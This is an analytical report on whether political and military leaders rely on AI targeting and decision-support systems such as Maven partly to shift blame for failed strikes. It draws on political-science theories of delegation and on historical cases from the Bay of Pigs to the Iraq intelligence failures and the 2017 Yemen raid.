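# Blame avoidance as a motive for delegating security decisions to AI

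## What it means to delegate a security decision to AI, and to do so to avoid blame

Blame avoidance means acting to reduce the blame one will bear for a bad outcome, whether or not the act improves the outcome. Suppose a defence minister must decide whether to bomb a walled compound. An AI system has combined satellite images with phone records, labelled the compound a military site and ranked an air strike first among the options. The minister approves the strike. If it turns out to have killed families, the minister can say that "the system assessed it as a military site". Does knowing beforehand that they can say this make ministers more willing to rely on the system?

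Political scientists have studied this motive in delegation to human agents since the 1980s, when Morris Fiorina and Kent Weaver described politicians who delegate decisions to shift the blame. Applying the idea to software and war requires some care with wording.

### Principals, agents and machines

Delegation means letting another person, body or machine make a decision that one has the authority to make oneself. The principal is the one who delegates, and the agent acts on the principal's behalf. In this report, the principals are leaders, meaning political office-holders and senior commanders with authority over security decisions. Security decisions are decisions about using force, choosing targets, handling a crisis or acting on a threat assessment. An operator carries out such a decision. An AI adviser is an AI system that supplies assessments, target nominations or recommended courses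 of action to the people who formally decide.

Whether software can be an "agent" is debatable. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) breaks the standard principal-agent model into six assumptions and examines how well each fits AI in public administration. Some fit easily. The system's output affects what happens to the principal, and the principal cannot see how the system reached it. Others fit only with adjustment. The model assumes a self-interested agent who may shirk. Software has no interests, but biased training data or a badly specified objective can pull its output away from what the principal wanted. The model also assumes that the principal has more bargaining power, whereas governments often buy on vendors' terms and lose the staff who could do the work by hand.

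Their cases are tax, welfare and bail, but the reasoning also applies to defence ministries. An AI adviser is also easier to blame than a human agent, because it has no career to protect and won't resign, leak or testify against the minister, as a human might. This holds at least until the AI's maker objects or an investigator reads the logs.

### What AI advisers do in armed forces now

The best-documented AI adviser is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes for the Pentagon and for NATO. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes its use in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The software merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and generates a course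 of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. A commander selects a strike package by clicking on a screen.

The program began in 2017 as a way to sort drone footage. In late 2024 it added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and commanders could use it to list targets by type (such as missile batteries or senior commanders), rank them by strategic importance, and get a new list within minutes of a strike. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

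Use of Maven has spread fast. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). A wider licence for the Marine Corps took effect on 1 October (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). NATO announced in August that its own version had reached full operational capability (M.L.R. Smith, *Strategy and AI, Part I*, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), and *Melting the frozen middle* (Forces News) reports that everyone in Allied Command Operations now has access. Most of these users presumably never approve a strike. The same is presumably true of most users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general service for generative AI, which more than 2 million people used in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users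 in one week*, 2026).

AI has a less direct part in decisions to go to war. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, sort its possible contributions into three levels. Low-level analysis detects enemy vehicles in an image, medium-level analysis finds patterns in an enemy's movements or communications, and high-level analysis produces probable scenarios and may recommend courses of action. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, report that AI already contributes to intelligence collection and analysis, and that contractors have tested systems for predicting an adversary's attacks. They describe a more direct role in the decision itself as speculative, but elsewhere in the article as imminent and inevitable.

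They see two ways AI could take on that role. Decision-support systems could inform the people who choose, or automated self-defence could in effect start a war without anyone choosing to, for instance through an automatic response to a cyberattack or a clash between unmanned submarines. Governments have largely ruled out automating the use of nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. That agreement doesn't settle how heavily the human in control will rely on the software's output.

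A minister who reads a briefing on enemy troop movements may not know which of its findings came from software. This limits blame avoidance as a motive, because people cannot plan to blame software if they do not know it was used.

### Three degrees of delegation

Leaders can hand over more or less of a decision, and it helps to keep three degrees apart.

- **Taking advice.** The leader lets the AI adviser settle a question of fact or probability (is the compound a barracks?) and weighs the answer with everything else before deciding.
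- **Approving a recommended default.** The output already has the form of a decision, and it stands unless the leader finds a reason to reject it.
- **Letting the system act.** The leader sets the conditions in advance, and the machine acts on each case without a person deciding it.

A leader who approves a default may have less authority in practice than one who takes advice, even though both sign the decision. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support for managers, explains why, using a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority belongs to whoever controls information and initiative. A minister who chooses among options that software has selected, ordered and described still has formal authority but may have lost much of the real authority.

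A fast pace pushes leaders from using AI as advice towards using it as a default. US forces struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days against Iran, or roughly one every four minutes, day and night. Many officers share such work, so this rate doesn't show how much time each target received, but no single leader can have weighed them all. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval will become "a mere formality".

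The reasons for letting an AI system act are plainest in cyber operations. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists greater speed, less need for a command link (an advantage inside a network with no outside connection) and the number of software agents, which may be too many for people to manage one by one. It also warns that if commanders delegate for reasons other than reliability, the agents may be poorly equipped for the decisions they receive, and mistakes will multiply. Avoiding blame is one such reason, and the warning applies well beyond cyber operations.

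### Blame, responsibility and accountability

Blame, responsibility and accountability are different things, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Blame is what observers assign after a bad outcome. Responsibility is how much blame a person deserves, whatever observers think. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a parliament, a court martial or an electorate.

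A person can bear one of these without the others, as a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha shows. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men on their way home from an olive press and tore an arm off a third. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Whatever responsibility the commander bore, no public forum made anyone answer for the strike, and the public could not have blamed the software until 2026, when its role became known.

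Erskine (2024) argues in *AI and the future of IR* that only a moral agent can deserve blame, meaning one able to understand its actions, reflect on its reasons and act on that reflection, and that present AI systems are instead tools of the people and states that use them. Filler (2026) applies this point to commanders in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, arguing that the burden of a decision to harm stays with the humans who make it, even when the harm is justified. Some philosophers are less sure that someone always bears this burden. They use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm done through a machine for which no person is fairly responsible.

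Observers need not accept any of these arguments. Erskine and Miller worry that people who see AI as increasingly human will credit it with an agency it lacks and so let leaders "off the moral hook". Blame can also fall on the people who build or use the system. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) remark in *Integrators at War*, an earlier version of their article, that people commonly fault either the design or the user when such systems fail. Faulting the design means blaming the manufacturer, but "the user" is ambiguous because their scheme applies the term to both the political leader and the adviser. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled.

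### Telling the blame motive from the others

Leaders have many other reasons to rely on AI, and officials state them openly. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the Iran campaign, said AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy could react. AI can also help forces strike more targets. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) repeats a Washington Post report that 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI. Erskine and Miller also cite the pressure to keep up with adversaries. Saving money is a weaker reason than in civilian offices because, although software saves analysts' time, the contract ceiling for Maven exceeds $1 billion and secure computing is expensive.

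Accuracy is the most contested reason. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, presents AI as a way to make decisions better as well as faster. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The number of strikes that Maven aided remains classified, so outsiders cannot settle the question. A rise in deaths after Maven was introduced does not show that Maven caused it.

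None of these officials mentions blame, but none would be likely to, so their silence is weak evidence either way. Leaders' actions are also limited evidence of their motives. For example, a minister who consults a good AI adviser may both make fewer mistakes and gain an excuse for those that remain.

A little algebra separates the two benefits. Suppose a strike goes wrong with probability *p* if the minister decides alone and *q* if the minister follows the AI adviser. Let *B* be the blame for a failure after deciding alone, and *d* the blame discount, the share of that blame which the minister sheds by having followed the adviser. Following the adviser then lowers the minister's expected blame by

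*pB* − *q*(1 − *d*)*B* = (*p* − *q*)*B* + *qdB*.

The term (*p* − *q*)*B* comes from making fewer mistakes, which is good for the public. The term *qdB* comes only from the excuse. If both probabilities are 10 per cent, *B* is 100 units and the discount is 30 per cent, following the software reduces the minister's expected blame by 3 units without making anyone in the compound safer. If *q* rises to 12 per cent, the software is wrong more often than the minister, but following it still reduces the minister's expected blame by 1.6 units.

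The best evidence of the blame motive would thus be that leaders rely more on AI when they expect more blame, while accuracy and the harm from a mistake stay constant. Ideally, the human and the machine would be equally accurate, so that the AI's only advantage would be as an excuse. Harm has to stay constant because a conscientious leader wants the more accurate adviser most when the most lives are at stake, which would otherwise be indistinguishable from fear of blame.

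Publicity can also help distinguish blame avoidance from other motives. An AI adviser works as an excuse only with people who know about it, so a blame-avoiding leader should rely on AI more when the forum will learn of it, whereas publicity should not matter to a leader who wants speed. A wish for better decisions also does not easily explain why a leader would settle on a strike before asking for the AI assessment. The blame discount can turn negative if observers reach an abdication judgment, the view that an official gave up a duty to use their own judgment, and blame the official more for it. Leaders who expect this should rely on AI less, even if it is as accurate as before.

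Fear of blame can also influence a leader who never wanted an excuse. Once a recommendation is on record, a leader who rejects it risks the override penalty, which is the extra blame for a failure after going against the adviser. From outside, following the recommendation to avoid that penalty looks much like automation bias, which Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* defines as over-relying on an automated system, or handing it too much of one's thinking, even despite contradictory evidence. Automation bias involves no calculation about blame, so it should be just as strong when nobody will ever review the decision.

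Blame avoidance can be anticipatory, where officials arrange before a failure for blame to fall elsewhere, or reactive, where they deflect blame afterwards. Only anticipatory blame avoidance can be a motive for delegating. A minister may have used AI purely for speed and thought of blaming it only after something went wrong. Whatever officials said about AI after the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 therefore cannot by itself establish why they used it.

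All these comparisons require measuring accuracy. That is possible in principle for targets, since investigators can often find out what a building was, but it may be impossible for the decision to start a war. Müller and colleagues give the example of a pre-emptive strike based on an AI reading of enemy troop movements. Once the strike has happened, nobody can know whether the enemy would have attacked.

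## How political science came to see delegation as a way of shifting blame, 1982 to 2016

The idea that officials delegate to escape blame began as an explanation for why the US Congress gave away power. James Madison, who helped write the Constitution, expected legislators to grab power. By the mid-twentieth century, however, they were passing laws that told an agency to set "fair and reasonable" rates and left it to decide what those were. *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation* (Postell 2019) calls the usual explanation the "abdication hypothesis", which holds that members of Congress care more about re-election than about controlling policy, so they leave unpopular choices to unelected officials.

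The scholars who worked on this puzzle asked what a politician gains and loses by handing over a decision. Much of their reasoning also applies to ministers and commanders, although regulating railways is very different from approving an air strike.

### Fiorina's trade of credit for blame

The political scientist Morris Fiorina wrote in *The Decline of Collective Responsibility in American Politics* that officials are continually tempted to "pass the buck" because the Constitution divides power so finely that no single official, not even the president, is responsible for the results.

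A legislature that wants to regulate an industry can write the rules into a statute and let the courts enforce them, or it can set up an agency to do the regulating. By the 1980s the agency seemed the natural choice. In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) pointed out that many politicians of the late nineteenth century had not thought so, and surveyed four possible reasons for the change. Legislators may have believed that agencies work better, held an ideology that favoured administrators, been unsure how regulation would turn out, or wanted to escape the costs, "political and otherwise", of regulating directly. Fiorina was sceptical of the familiar claim that legislators delegate because modern problems are complex and time is short. He thought that politicians generally manage to master a complex subject when they have an incentive to do so.

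*A Theory of Legislative Delegation* (Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson, 1982) gives the fullest account from the time of the model that came out of this work. In this model, a legislator who votes for a specific statute gets all the credit from the people it helps and all the blame from the people it hurts. If an agency does the regulating, voters direct some of both at the agency instead. Delegation therefore benefits the legislator when the agency takes more blame than credit.

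In symbols, let *B* again be the blame for acting directly and *d* the blame discount. Let *C* be the credit for acting directly and *c* the share of it that the agency absorbs. Delegation pays when

*dB* > *cC*.

Suppose a rule would bring a legislator 100 units of blame and 60 of credit, and an agency would absorb 30 per cent of each. By delegating, the legislator avoids 30 units of blame and loses 18 units of credit, and so is better off.

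Fiorina drew several predictions from this. If a regulation benefits most congressional districts, members should prefer a statute, since there is more credit than blame to be had. If it imposes net costs on most districts, they should prefer an agency. (He added that wide support in Congress for creating an agency should make us suspicious about how many people will benefit from it.)

How much a legislator gains from delegating also depends on who is organised. A well-organised group that benefits from regulation knows which legislators to thank, even when an agency delivers the benefit. If the costs fall on a scattered and uninformed public, that public will blame the agency at least in part. Legislators gain most from delegating in this case, because they keep most of the credit and avoid much of the blame. When the losers are organised, they will trace their losses back to Congress anyway,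 and delegating achieves little. Fiorina thought this might explain why Congress wrote the environmental laws of the period in such detail. Aranson and colleagues objected that he had confused how detailed a statute is with who enforces it.

By Fiorina's reasoning, an air strike abroad offers good conditions for shifting blame, at least until it becomes a scandal. The people who suffer most are concentrated and know exactly what happened to them, but they cannot vote in the country that bombed them. The voters who could punish the minister are scattered and rely on the news or the government for information.

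Agencies also appeal to legislators because agency officials answer to voters only indirectly and so can withstand more public anger than politicians can. A member of Congress can denounce an agency in public, then earn thanks for helping individual constituents with a problem that Congress created. Legislators who cannot tell what their constituents want, or which side in a conflict is stronger, can avoid taking a position by handing the problem to an agency with vague instructions. Fiorina (1986), in *Legislator Uncertainty, Legislative Control, and the Delegation of Legislative Power*, examined both this uncertainty and how much control legislators keep after delegating.

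### Weaver and the fear of blame

The model has an obvious weakness as an account of politicians' motives, because it doesn't explain why they would give up credit to shift blame. An agency takes both, and scholars at the time believed that politicians depended on getting credit. Political scientists held this view well into the 1980s, according to *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of US asbestos policy.

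In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Kent Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones. The reason is negativity bias, voters' tendency to react more strongly to real or possible losses than to gains. A voter whose pension falls by £50 a month remembers it on election day better than one whose pension rises by £50. Political opponents add to the effect. Weaver (2013), in *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap*, observes that because people pay more attention to negative messages, politicians have good reason to keep producing them about each other.

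Negativity bias makes delegation more attractive to politicians. If each unit of blame hurts a politician *λ* times as much as a unit of credit helps, and an agency would absorb a share *d* of the blame *B* and a share *c* of the credit *C*, the politician gains by delegating when *λdB* > *cC*. Suppose a policy would bring 100 units of credit and 60 of blame, and the agency would absorb 30 per cent of each. Delegating would then lose the politician 30 units of credit and avoid 18 of blame. With *λ* = 1, the politician should keep the decision. With *λ* = 2, avoiding the 18 units of blame is worth 36 units of credit, so the politician should delegate. A leader who fears blame enough will therefore delegate even decisions that would probably make them more popular.

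Weaver found politicians giving up discretion that could have brought them credit in order to avoid blame. His later work on indexing shows how. A legislature that votes on pension increases can pass a generous one before an election and take the credit. If it links pensions to inflation by law, they rise automatically, so legislators get little credit but don't have to vote against an increase. They have handed the decision to a formula, which is a closer precedent for relying on software than any agency is, because a formula has no staff, interests or opinions of its own.

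Weaver listed eight strategies for avoiding blame. Most of them do not require an agent.

| Strategy | What the politician does | Needs an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agenda | Keeps a costly choice from coming up | No |
| Redefine the issue | Finds an option that spreads or hides the losses | No |
| Throw good money after bad | Spends more to put off a loss | No |
| Pass the buck | Makes someone else take the costly decision | Yes |
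| Find a scapegoat | Says that someone else caused the loss | Yes, or at least someone to accuse |
| Jump on the bandwagon | Switches to the popular side | No |
| Circle the wagons | Shares the decision with as many policymakers as possible | No, but needs willing colleagues |
| Stop me before I kill again | Rules out in advance a popular policy that the politician thinks is bad | No, though a binding rule helps |

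A politician passes the buck before the decision and usually looks for a scapegoat after it has gone wrong. The scapegoat can be a previous government or a foreign power, not just someone to whom the politician delegated. For a minister with an AI adviser, delegating to software is only one way to avoid blame, and some of the others are easier. A minister who is afraid of being blamed for a bombing can avoid asking for a list of targets, or insist that the whole cabinet approve it.

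### Agents and protocols

Later scholars tried to organise such lists. In *The Blame Game* (2011), the British political scientist Christopher Hood divided blame avoidance into presentational, agency and policy strategies. Presentational strategies use words, such as excuses, spin or a well-timed change of subject. Agency strategies, which include delegation, change who is formally responsible. Policy strategies change how an organisation works or what it does, so that individuals can be blamed for less.

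One policy strategy is to hide behind protocols. A social worker who scores a family's risk on an official checklist and acts on the total can say after a tragedy that they followed the procedure. They defend themselves without blaming anyone else, by saying they made no personal judgment that could have been wrong.

Officials can use an AI adviser to deflect blame in two ways. They can say "The system assessed it as a military site", which treats the software as an agent that made a mistake, or "We followed the approved targeting process, which includes an AI assessment", which treats it as part of a protocol. The protocol defence better withstands the philosophers' objection that only moral agents deserve blame, because it does not require anyone to believe that a machine can be at fault. It is weaker in that people can ask who approved the process.

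Hinterleitner and Sager (2016), in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, distinguish anticipatory from reactive blame avoidance, a difference they say scholars had largely neglected. In their scheme, officials who anticipate blame try to make an event less likely to attract it, mostly through policy strategies. They also try to put themselves in a better position in case it does, mostly through agency strategies, which give them more people to blame later. Once the event is public, officials react by trying to escape its consequences or, failing that, to limit them.

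Their example of an agency strategy is unusually close to the case of AI. Officials who are politically responsible for deciding whether to release dangerous prisoners early often rely on expert commissions to back up their decisions. The commission advises and the official decides, and most armed forces describe their use of AI in the same way. So an adviser may help an official avoid blame even when the official keeps all formal authority.

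Hinterleitner and Sager also describe limits on the strategy. Officials need to know where blame is likely to arise, and they need the authority to move responsibility elsewhere, which colleagues and subordinates may resist. They cannot delegate everything, and they lose a chance to claim credit each time they delegate, so they should save delegation for the riskiest decisions. Hinterleitner and Sager infer that fields with frequent crises should contain more delegation and other blame-spreading arrangements than calm ones. If they are right, security policy should contain many such arrangements. Finding them would not prove that officials delegate to avoid blame, though, since governments also consult more experts when mistakes are more dangerous.

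### Did legislators delegate for other reasons?

The best-developed rival theory explains delegation without appealing to blame. *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) compares two flawed ways for Congress to make policy, delegating it or writing it in committees, which trade favours and often lack information. In the tariff act of 1930, Congress set the rates itself, largely using numbers supplied by the industries concerned. Four years later it allowed the president to change tariffs instead.

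Agencies know more than legislators, but they may use their freedom to pursue their own aims. The House, the Senate and the president must all agree to overturn an agency's decision by law, so an agency can move policy in its own direction as long as one of them likes the result. Political scientists call this bureaucratic drift. In Epstein and O'Halloran's theory, legislators delegate until the harm from further drift equals the benefit of avoiding their own bad procedures, and they almost always limit the agency's power.

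Some cases fit both theories. Epstein and O'Halloran count the closing of military bases among the decisions that Congress handles badly and therefore delegates. But members of Congress who let others choose the bases also escape the anger of the towns that lose them. Because members have both a good reason and a self-serving one to delegate, it is hard to tell which motivated them. The same difficulty arises when a minister consults an accurate AI adviser.

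Other evidence distinguishes the theories better. Postell reports the finding that Congress delegates broadly when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and narrowly when control is divided. Policy concerns easily explain this pattern, since legislators trust an ally to do what they want. Blame avoidance explains it poorly, because a legislator who only wanted to shift blame would presumably rather shift it to a president from the other party.

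Lavertu (2015), in *For fear of popular politics?*, tested the two explanations against each other on significant US statutes. He found that legislators delegated less on issues that attracted more public attention, the opposite of what one might expect if they delegate to escape blame. By one calculation, statutes on high-attention issues contained 48 per cent fewer delegating provisions than statutes on low-attention issues. Legislators seem generally to keep control of decisions that voters care about.

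That result is serious evidence against blame avoidance as a general explanation, but Lavertu did not find that the motive was absent. Further analyses suggested that legislators delegate out of fear of *future* attention in unusual cases, when they disagree strongly enough among themselves. A commander's position is closer to these cases than to the usual one. Most targeting decisions attract no public attention when they are made, but one that kills children attracts a great deal afterwards. It is reasonable to expect the blame motive to be strong in some security decisions and weak in most.

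### Can a principal keep control and lose the blame?

Later research found that legislators often keep control of the decisions they delegate, contrary to what the abdication hypothesis assumes. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue that legislators who look passive can have substantial power over what agencies do, provided they can learn what the experts have done. Under "fire alarm" oversight, legislators wait for affected groups to complain instead of monitoring everything an agency does. They can also control an agency through its procedures, for example by requiring it to consult certain interests before it decides.

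It is hard to dispute that a principal who still controls an agent should take the blame for what the agent does. Principals can escape it anyway, because blame depends on what observers notice, and observers rarely notice procedures. Even scholars can miss this control. If an agency obeys because it fears punishment, Congress never needs to punish it, and the lack of punishment looks exactly like a lack of interest. A principal can therefore have firm control and appear to have none, which is the ideal position for shifting blame. Blame may depend even less on power than this suggests, since *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* (Hill 2015) notes earlier experiments in which principals shifted blame to agents who had effectively no power.

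Ministers control AI advisers just as quietly. Their officials choose the data, the definition of a target and the level of confidence at which the software flags one. A voter who hears that "the system" picked a building will not know whether the minister's department lowered that level to get a longer list of targets.

### Would voters see through it?

A rival candidate has a motive to tell voters that the incumbent is hiding behind an agency, which might keep them from being misled. Aranson and colleagues argued in 1982 that rivals will seldom find this worthwhile, because most regulations cost each voter too little to notice, and a campaign to explain who is responsible benefits everyone whether or not they help pay for it. This argument works for freight prices but is less convincing for a bombing that has been on the front page for a week.

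Fox and Jordan (2011) offer a better reply in *Delegation and accountability*, because their argument does not depend on inattentive voters. In their model, a politician can set policy directly or delegate to an expert bureaucrat, and weighs how each choice will affect both policy and re-election. Under some conditions, delegation gives the politician a degree of plausible deniability that direct action does not.

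A simplified example shows how delegation can give legislators deniability even when voters reason well. Suppose half of all legislators are honest and half secretly serve an industry. Honest legislators never write a favour to the industry into law, so voters know that any legislator who does is dishonest. Now suppose that both kinds leave the matter to an expert agency, the honest ones because the agency knows more, and that the agency rules for the industry four times in ten, whoever delegated to it. When it does, voters should still think there is a 50 per cent chance that the legislator is honest, because the ruling gives no information about the legislator. The dishonest legislator gets the favour only four times in ten, but stays in office.

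The example works only because honest legislators delegate too. If they never did, delegating would itself be a sign of dishonesty. Expertise and blame avoidance are rival explanations for delegation, but legislators who delegate for expertise also provide cover for those who do it to avoid blame. Similarly, if careful ministers routinely follow an AI adviser because it is accurate, a reckless minister who follows it looks no different from them when a strike goes wrong. A more accurate adviser would then give the reckless minister better cover, at least for mistakes that a careful minister could also have made.

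Limiting delegation can therefore help voters, and Fox and Jordan find that it does in some circumstances. Voters see more clearly what kind of politician they have elected, but they lose the benefit of the expertise, so whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how good the expert is. Epstein and O'Halloran expect the trade-off to be poor in Congress, because restricting delegation would send decisions back to the committees that handle them worst.

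### Does an AI system make a suitable agent?

According to these theories, an agent is useful for shifting blame if observers can see it, regard its judgment as separate from the principal's, and find it plausible that a sensible principal would have relied on it.

Software is often less visible than a regulatory agency, which has an address and publishes its rulings. The public learned of Maven's part in the 2019 Barisha strike only seven years later. Secrecy may still help a leader who has the authority to lift it. Fiorina's legislators had to give up some credit along with the blame, but a minister can keep quiet about the software when a strike succeeds and mention it when one fails. The minister then loses no credit, so *c* in the model falls to zero and delegating is worthwhile whenever the blame discount is above zero. This would be hard to repeat, because a public that hears about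 the software only after disasters will eventually suspect that it is being used to avoid blame, and soldiers or journalists may reveal its role first.

A greater difficulty is that an AI adviser is less separate from a ministry than an agency is from Congress. Congress can give an agency its own legal mandate and leadership, but an AI adviser has neither, and the ministry buys it, configures it and can switch it off. A minister who takes its advice and then signs the order has a weak claim that someone else decided. The claim is somewhat stronger if the minister lets the system act, although the minister still set the conditions under which it acts. The company that built the software is separate, but it has lawyers and a reputation to defend, and may say publicly that the ministry misused its product. Yet the experiments with powerless agents suggest that observers may not demand much separateness,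 and a minister who defends a decision by saying they followed a protocol doesn't need a separate party to blame.

A minister's claim to have relied on the software is more believable for some tasks than for others. Testers can measure how well it recognises vehicles by using images where they know the answer. If the system has a good record on such tests, the minister can say that any careful person would have relied on it. No comparable record exists for predicting whether an enemy is about to attack, so AI should protect a minister less from blame for starting a war than for hitting the wrong building. However, that protection depends on the system's reputation at the time, which may be better than its record.

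Fiorina thought agencies were useful partly because they can withstand public anger, and public anger has no effect on software. But an agency also has a head, whom a legislature can question and force out of office. Software cannot resign, so a parliament that wants a resignation may demand the minister's instead.

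## How leaders moved blame for security failures before AI

Long before AI, leaders tried to shift the blame for failed wars, raids and air strikes onto generals, intelligence agencies and one another. Press conferences, inquiries and memoirs show who took the blame in the end, but they are less reliable evidence of motive. A defence secretary who names an admiral after a disputed strike may be shifting blame or may be telling the truth about who gave the order.

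### Congress and the decision to go to war

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which it last used in 1942. Congress has since authorised some wars by ordinary vote, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but presidents have fought others without asking, beginning with Korea in 1950. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher calls this abdication. *Congressional Abdication, Legal Theory, and Deliberative Democracy* (Williams, 2000) summarises his argument that Congress has given way to presidents on war and spending and has even endorsed readings of the Constitution that shrink its own authority. Fisher doesn't object to Congress delegating regulation, which he thinks is necessary.

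Fear of blame is one explanation for why Congress lets presidents decide whether to go to war. Schoenbrod (1999), in *Delegation and Democracy*, points out that the Constitution requires majorities in both houses to commit forces to combat, and that a fifth of the members can insist on a recorded vote, so voters would know whom to blame. He argues that Congress "found it convenient" to leave the decision to presidents instead. A member who never voted on a war can praise it if it goes well and attack it if it doesn't. Hillary Clinton voted for the 2002 Iraq authorisation, and Barack Obama used that vote against her in the 2008 Democratic primaries.

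Schoenbrod's best evidence that legislators avoid such votes comes from regulation. In the 1990s Congress gave itself a fast procedure for voting down new agency rules. Agencies issued thousands of rules in the procedure's first eighteen months. Legislators criticised many of them, but the Senate voted on one and the House on none. He concludes that members flee from responsibility. They may also have seen little point in passing resolutions that the president, whose agencies wrote the rules, could veto.

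Williams and the legal scholar Neal Devins both have reservations about the word "abdication". Devins agrees that Congress treats war differently from other matters, and he too explains this by members' wish to be re-elected, but he sees no strong reason to think that they fool anyone. He argues that voters who disliked the arrangement could elect people who promised to vote on wars, so Congress may be giving the public what it wants. But it is hard for voters to express that preference when they choose between two candidates on dozens of issues at once. Williams ends up closer to Fisher than he began, concluding that strong involvement by Congress in war is probably necessary.

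A president is an unusual agent for legislators to delegate to, because he wants the power and has voters of his own. He also takes most of the credit for a victory, so legislators who leave a war to him give up that credit. This fits Weaver's view that politicians fear blame more than they want credit.

### Presidents and their advisers

In April 1961 about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro. They lost within three days. President Kennedy, who had approved the plan, called himself "the responsible officer of the Government" at a press conference on 21 April. Three days later the White House said he opposed any attempt to shift the responsibility elsewhere. His approval in Gallup's polls rose from 78 to 83 per cent.

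The consequences were worse for the CIA's leaders. Allen Dulles, the director, left that November, and Richard Bissell, who had run the operation, left in February 1962. Kennedy reportedly told Bissell that in a parliamentary system Kennedy himself would have had to resign, but that in the American system Bissell and Dulles had to go. Two of Kennedy's aides, Arthur Schlesinger and Theodore Sorensen, later published histories that put much of the fault on the advice he had received. Dulles drafted a reply but never published it. The most famous case of a president accepting blame therefore also shows that a leader can claim responsibility while leaving most of the penalty to others.

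The Iraq weapons assessments are the closest precedent for an AI adviser, because the advice concerned a question of fact. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President Bush decided to invade, but no chemical or biological stockpiles turned up. By July 2003 Bush was already using the agencies as an excuse. When reporters asked about a doubtful claim in his State of the Union address that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, he answered that the intelligence services had cleared the speech. George Tenet, the CIA director, accepted responsibility for the clearance in a statement the same day.

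The official inquiries then concentrated on the intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in July 2004 that most of the agencies' main judgments overstated the evidence or lacked support in it. A presidential commission reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong", but Bush had not authorised it to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence. The Senate committee published its findings on that only in June 2008, well after Bush's re-election. Tenet resigned in 2004 and received the Presidential Medal of Freedom from Bush that December. In his 2007 memoir, he complained that the White House had scapegoated him by leaking his remark that the weapons case was a "slam dunk".

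The agencies had made serious mistakes, so much of this blame was fair. They misjudged whether Iraq had the weapons, but whether to invade if it did was the president's decision. Bush made this distinction in December 2005, when he said that much of the intelligence had turned out to be wrong and that he was responsible for the decision to go into Iraq. A leader who says this gets some credit for taking responsibility while reminding everyone of the excuse. A minister could use almost the same words about an AI assessment.

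Leaders do not necessarily plan these shifts of blame. In *Presidential Lightning Rods* (1994), the political scientist Richard Ellis studied officials who drew criticism that might otherwise have reached the president, such as John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state. Ellis warned that the lightning rod metaphor suggests a presidential strategy where there may be none, and hides the calculations of the subordinate and of the president's opponents. Opponents of a popular president may find it safer to attack his secretary of state, so how far blame moves depends partly on them.

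### Two disputes over who gave the order

In January 2017, days after taking office, President Trump approved a raid on an al-Qaeda stronghold in Yemen. A Navy SEAL, William "Ryan" Owens, died in the fighting, and US forces lost a $75 million aircraft (MPR News, 2017). The Pentagon said the raid killed 14 militants and captured valuable intelligence. Yemeni officials said 29 people besides Owens died, including 15 women and children, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump slams Senator McCain's criticism of Yemen mission that left soldier dead*.

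Trump cited his generals first to defend the raid as a success and later to shift the blame for it. On 9 February, after Senator John McCain had declined to call the raid a success, Trump wrote that Owens had died on "a winning mission" and gave as his authority James Mattis, the retired general who was his defence secretary. By the end of the month he was telling Fox News that the raid "was something they wanted to do", meaning the generals, and that "they lost Ryan", in remarks quoted by Military Times (2017). He also called them the most respected generals in decades, which strengthened the excuse, since few people would fault a new president for listening to such men.

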